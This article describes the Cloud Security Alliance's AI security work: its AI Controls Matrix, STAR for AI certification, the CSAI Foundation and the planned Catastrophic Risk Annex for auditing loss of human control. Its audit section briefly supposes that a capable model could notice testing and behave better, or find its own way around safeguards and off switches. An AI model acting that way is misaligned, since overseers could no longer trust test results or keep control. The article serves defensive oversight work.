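CSA's current work on AI grew out of a blog post, *Hi ChatGPT, please help Cybersecurity* (Reavis, 2023), published on 31 January 2023, two months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Reavis proposed that CSA quickly write a white paper about ChatGPT. He suggested covering how attackers and defenders could use it, how someone could attack the chatbot itself, and how a business could use it safely. He expected AI to spread for the same reason the cloud had. Programmers could order computing power automatically through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another, and OpenAI now offered AI the same way.

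In the post, Reavis recalled a 2021 talk at the hacker conference DEF CON in which researchers with the Singapore government showed how rented AI could improve phishing emails. He wrote that they had used ChatGPT, but it didn't exist yet, so he probably meant GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

On 24 April 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance (2023) released a draft of the paper, organized around the same four subjects. Reavis's part is therefore better documented here than it is for CCSK or STAR. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Implications of ChatGPT* (2023), the final version from August, lists Kurt Seifried, SecurityPortal's former Linux writer, as a contributor.

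Reavis also predicted in the April announcement that companies would adopt AI much as they had adopted the cloud, and mostly through the cloud. A typical company already had to check a handful of infrastructure providers and thousands of software services, and he thought the software services were the bigger problem. He wanted CSA to extend its controls and certificates to AI and write new ones where necessary.

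### The AI Safety Initiative

In July 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) appointed Caleb Sima, a security entrepreneur and executive, to chair its AI Safety Initiative (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). CSA formally launched the initiative on 12 December with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also took part. By then, more than 1,500 people had joined, a record for a CSA project.

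The initiative's stated aim was to publish guidelines and tools that would help organisations of any size use AI in a "safe, ethical, and compliant manner". It would start with generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but structure its safeguards to help prepare for much more powerful systems. Reavis told Techstrong TV that CSA had started the initiative much as CSA itself had begun, "almost like a company within a company". Most of the initiative's early output dealt with ordinary companies using AI. CSA did not announce a project on catastrophic risks until 2026.

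### What carried over from the cloud

The initiative's main product is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a list of security controls for AI systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) had 243 controls when it came out in July 2025. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the current version has 247 controls in 18 domains and includes all of the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM). The CCM has 207 controls, so about 40 of the AICM's controls are new.

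This makes sense because an AI service also runs on servers, with staff accounts and encryption keys that someone has to protect. The audit-policy control A&A-01, for example, has nearly the same wording in both lists, but the instructions for checking it differ. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), CSA asks auditors to confirm that a company includes its AI features in routine penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins.

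Thirteen of the new controls form a domain on model security. They cover threats such as tampering with a model, stealing its weights (the numbers set during training) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Other new controls are in the older domains, including AIS-11, which consists of a single sentence: "Establish security boundaries for agents." An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or changing records, instead of only answering questions.

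Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. Under the guidelines, an auditor would first ask for a list of what the agent may do, such as look up orders and refund up to $100. The auditor would then check that something outside the agent enforces the list, such as a filter that blocks every other request, so that the shop isn't relying on the agent to obey. Next, the auditor would check whether a customer could persuade the agent to break its rules. The auditor would also read the logs for forbidden actions, find out whether anyone investigated them, and see whether a person has to confirm sensitive steps. Finally, the auditor would check that the shop had used what it learned from violations to revise the limits.

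AIS-11 doesn't specify how strict the boundaries must be. A shop that let its agent refund any amount might pass if it wrote that rule down and enforced it, unless the auditor objected that the rule was unreasonable. CSA asks auditors to use professional judgement, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same agent.

Bregkou, a CSA research analyst, also compared the AICM with laws and other standards. Only 20% of its controls have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and 34% have none. Most of the difference is in infrastructure security, which the Act doesn't prescribe. The comparison shows only what the AICM covers and the Act doesn't, so a company can't use these percentages to judge how close it is to obeying the law.

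*Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, a practitioner's overview in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, approved of CSA's decision to build on existing standards but did not test the matrix. No public outside study appears to have measured whether companies that follow the AICM have fewer or less serious incidents.

### Certifying people and companies

For individuals, CSA offers the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential, the AI counterpart of CCSK. The Cloud Security Alliance web page *CSAI Foundation* lists Northeastern University as co-developer. In March 2026 CSA announced three more tracks, for executives, for security staff who work with agents, and for high school students. It also plans a certification for AI agents themselves, based partly on tests of their behaviour.

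For companies, the Cloud Security Alliance launched STAR for AI on 23 October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to an AI version of the CAIQ questionnaire, as cloud providers do with the original. A month later, the Alliance named Microsoft and Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, as the first organisations to reach Level 2 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

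Level 2 means something different for AI than for the cloud. A cloud provider's outside auditor checks it against the CCM. For AI, Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lists three requirements: a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI), a completed questionnaire, and a score from Valid-AI-ted, CSA's AI scoring service. An outside auditor checks the company's management system for the ISO certificate, but the company itself answers the questions about AICM controls, and Valid-AI-ted grades the answers.

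In 2025, Reavis described Valid-AI-ted as somewhere between a self-assessment and "a really good experienced auditor". CSA also lets companies answer "yes" to a control that has minor gaps, if they document the gaps and set a date for fixing them. CSA called Level 2 an "initial version" and promised to strengthen it, but a year later an entry in its registry still described Level 2 as the scored questionnaire plus the ISO certificate. A customer should therefore read Level 2 as good evidence that a company has an organised way of managing AI, and weaker evidence that any particular safeguard works.

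### The CSAI Foundation

On 23 March 2026, at the RSA Conference, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation to take over and expand this work. CSA said it did so because a dedicated organisation could work faster and on a larger scale. The legal form probably mattered too, because the foundation, unlike CSA, is a 501(c)(3) charity, which philanthropic funders can support more easily. One of its first backers was Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

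CSA describes the foundation's mission for 2026 as "Securing the Agentic Control Plane". In computer networking, the control plane is the part that decides where data should go. For agents, CSA uses the term for everything that determines which agent is making a request, what it may do, how several agents work together, what they are doing, and why anyone should trust them. A company that protects only the model could still give an agent too much access to its payment system.

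The foundation started with six programmes, and their results so far are uneven:

- **AI Risk Observatory.** CSA planned to assign identification numbers to security flaws in AI agents under CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It gained the authority to issue CVE numbers in April, but Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) limits the initial scope to flaws in CSA's own software tools.
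- **Agentic Best Practices.** This programme acquired two existing specifications. The compliance company Vanta contributed one for checking an agent's actions as they happen, and the consultant Josh Woodruff agreed to transfer one for governing agents. Their original authors continue to lead both.
- **Education.** CSA held a summit on agent security in April and announced the new TAISE tracks.
- **CxOtrust.** This programme brings executives together to discuss AI risks. The foundation has held meetings for CISOs in Washington, San Francisco and New York and written a report on them.
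- **Global Assurance and Trust.** This programme covers STAR for AI, which already existed. CSA updated the AICM behind it in June.
- **Future Forward.** This programme includes the Catastrophic Risk Annex, which is still in progress.

In August CSA added a seventh programme, the AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which focuses on containing and recovering from AI failures. The foundation has mostly extended CSA's earlier work and adopted work by others, which is reasonable for its first few months.

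### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

The Annex is the foundation's most ambitious project. It will extend the AICM to risks with "large-scale, irreversible, and society-wide consequences", as CSA wrote in a 29 April blog post, *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026). CSA's examples are humans losing oversight of AI systems and systems behaving uncontrollably.

The project team is to identify the existing AICM controls most relevant to such risks, write new ones to fill gaps, and define the evidence auditors should demand. CSA thinks many existing controls are too abstract to check, too static to capture what a system does while running, or too narrow for failures that spread. It wants auditors to test directly whether an AI system can get around a step that needs human approval, and whether the limits on its actions stop it from gaining more power. They would also check that the off switch works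 under pressure, that operators can undo what the system did, and that monitoring picks up unexpected behaviour.

The April post set out four phases:

| Dates | Planned work |
| --- | --- |
| June–September 2026 | Turn catastrophic scenarios into controls that an auditor can check |
| October–December 2026 | Develop the tests |
| January–June 2027 | Run pilot assessments with AI labs, other companies and cloud providers, and train assessors |
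| July–December 2027 | Publish registry entries, comparisons between organisations and a report |

When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the Annex again on 5 August, it described three phases: writing the controls, convening experts to develop and stress-test them, and validating them in pilot audits. The phases have no dates and seem to describe kinds of work more than a schedule, since the expert group was already meeting. The announcement did not mention the registry entries or the report, and it is unclear whether CSA has dropped them or just left them out for brevity. Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, the project's web page, still gives December 2027 as the completion date, but it shows the writing of controls continuing into 2027, while the April plan had scheduled it to finish in September 2026.

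Coefficient Giving is the project's "founding benefactor", though CSA's announcements don't give the size of its support. Two CSA executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the work. The expert group draws on AI safety, cybersecurity and national security. By August, the latest date for which CSA has reported progress, the group was writing and stress-testing controls, but CSA's announcements had not included the text of any. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* had noted the same omission in April's announcement.

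### Can an audit catch a loss of control?

CSA justifies the Annex by arguing that developers and their customers already rely on approval steps, off switches and monitoring, so somebody should check whether these work. An off switch that fails in a drill will probably fail in an emergency. The argument seems right, and such checks would be useful even to people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

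A passed test is harder to interpret. Reavis's point from 1999, that nobody can prove a system secure, applies even more when the system can look for its own way around a safeguard. Auditors can only test the workarounds they think of. A capable model might also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. On Illumio's podcast *Live from Black Hat 2025*, Reavis said that the scientists who build AI models "are often very surprised" by what the models do. He also said that testers will need simulations because standard test cases don't work for AI.

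The Annex may also apply too late. In April CSA said it would focus on what auditors can test "in production", meaning in systems already in use, but a developer could lose control of a model earlier, while still training or testing it. CSA's chief analyst, Rich Mogull, treated escapes of AI models as a kind of industrial accident in CSA's *Downwind AI Escapes* (2026), so people at CSA are aware of the danger. The Annex could still cover it through the planned pilots with AI labs, but that will depend on what the labs let auditors see.

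CSA addresses the general worry by demanding several kinds of evidence, including logs from running systems, emergency drills and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This should catch more problems than a questionnaire would. But an audit can show only that a company has working controls for stopping its current models, not that those controls would stop a much more capable one. CSA also can't make anyone take part, and the most careless developers have the least reason to volunteer.

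### Who pays, and does it matter?

Coefficient Giving and three security companies fund the foundation's work as its "Vanguard" members. Cloud Security Alliance's *Qualys, Rubrik, and Zscaler Join CSAI Foundation as Vanguard Members* (2026) introduced the three companies on 4 August. Qualys and Zscaler also backed CSA when it was founded in 2009.

All three companies sell security products and can gain from guidance that favours their approach. Zscaler said it would bring its "zero trust perspective" to the foundation's standards. Rubrik, which sells software that monitors AI agents and undoes their mistakes, is the most closely involved. It is lead founding partner of the AI Resilience Center, where it will help guide research and governance, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). The centre is a "stakeholder" in the Annex.

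CSA calls the centre "vendor-neutral" and the foundation "independent". In support, it can cite an advisory committee for the centre, open peer review of some research, and a philanthropic grant for the Annex, which it describes as non-commercial. There is also no sign that Rubrik shaped the Annex's plan to test whether operators can undo an AI system's actions. CSA published that plan in April, before it announced Rubrik's role.

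The funders are more likely to influence which subjects the foundation takes up than to get it to publish something false. A security vendor has little reason to pay for research concluding that a company should use fewer agents. CSA doesn't explain in its announcements what happens when a funder's interests conflict with the foundation's advice, and there appears to be no outside review of the foundation's independence.

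AI developers may also have a conflict of interest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page lists people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on the leadership council, and the foundation's executive advisory committee also includes people from leading AI labs. Members of that committee can join the group writing the Annex, so the labs could help write the controls for auditing their own models. The labs also know the models best, so an annex written without them might miss important risks. Publishing the names and employers of the experts in the group would let outsiders judge its balance, but the project page names only the two leaders.

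### Reavis's views and present job

Reavis's interviews are a better guide to his views than press releases, where companies often polish the quotations. He is enthusiastic about AI and wants people to supervise it. Discussing automated audits with Techstrong TV in 2025, he said that "we need the human in the loop" but also need to embrace the technology. On the Illumio podcast, he argued that security staff should understand AI better than anyone else in their company, including the people building applications with it. He also complained that many people judge AI by a model they tried six months earlier.

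In 2025 CSA introduced a voluntary pledge on safety, ethics, transparency and privacy, which more than 100 companies signed within about a month. Reavis, who doesn't think every problem needs an audit straight away, described the pledge as a first step towards measuring companies properly and admitted copying the idea from CISA. Asked about robots in the same interview, he said CSA had no solutions yet but would have to work out controls for "catastrophic things when it gets kinetic", meaning when AI can do physical damage.

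By April 2026 he was describing "two exponentials at once", with AI models overtaking one another every month and employees spreading agents through their companies from the bottom up. He wanted businesses to be able to "say yes to agentic AI without losing control of it". In August he said organisations needed frameworks they could put into practice, "not just theoretical discussions about risk". He made much the same argument for the cloud in 2008. In both cases he assumed companies would adopt the technology anyway and tried to help them do so more safely. He doesn't argue for slowing AI down in any of these statements.

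Reavis is still CSA's chief executive and a board member, and Illena Armstrong is its president. Others, including Catteddu and Yeoh on the Annex, do much of the detailed work on AI. Reavis proposed the first paper, and since then his public role has mainly been to announce and argue for the programmes.
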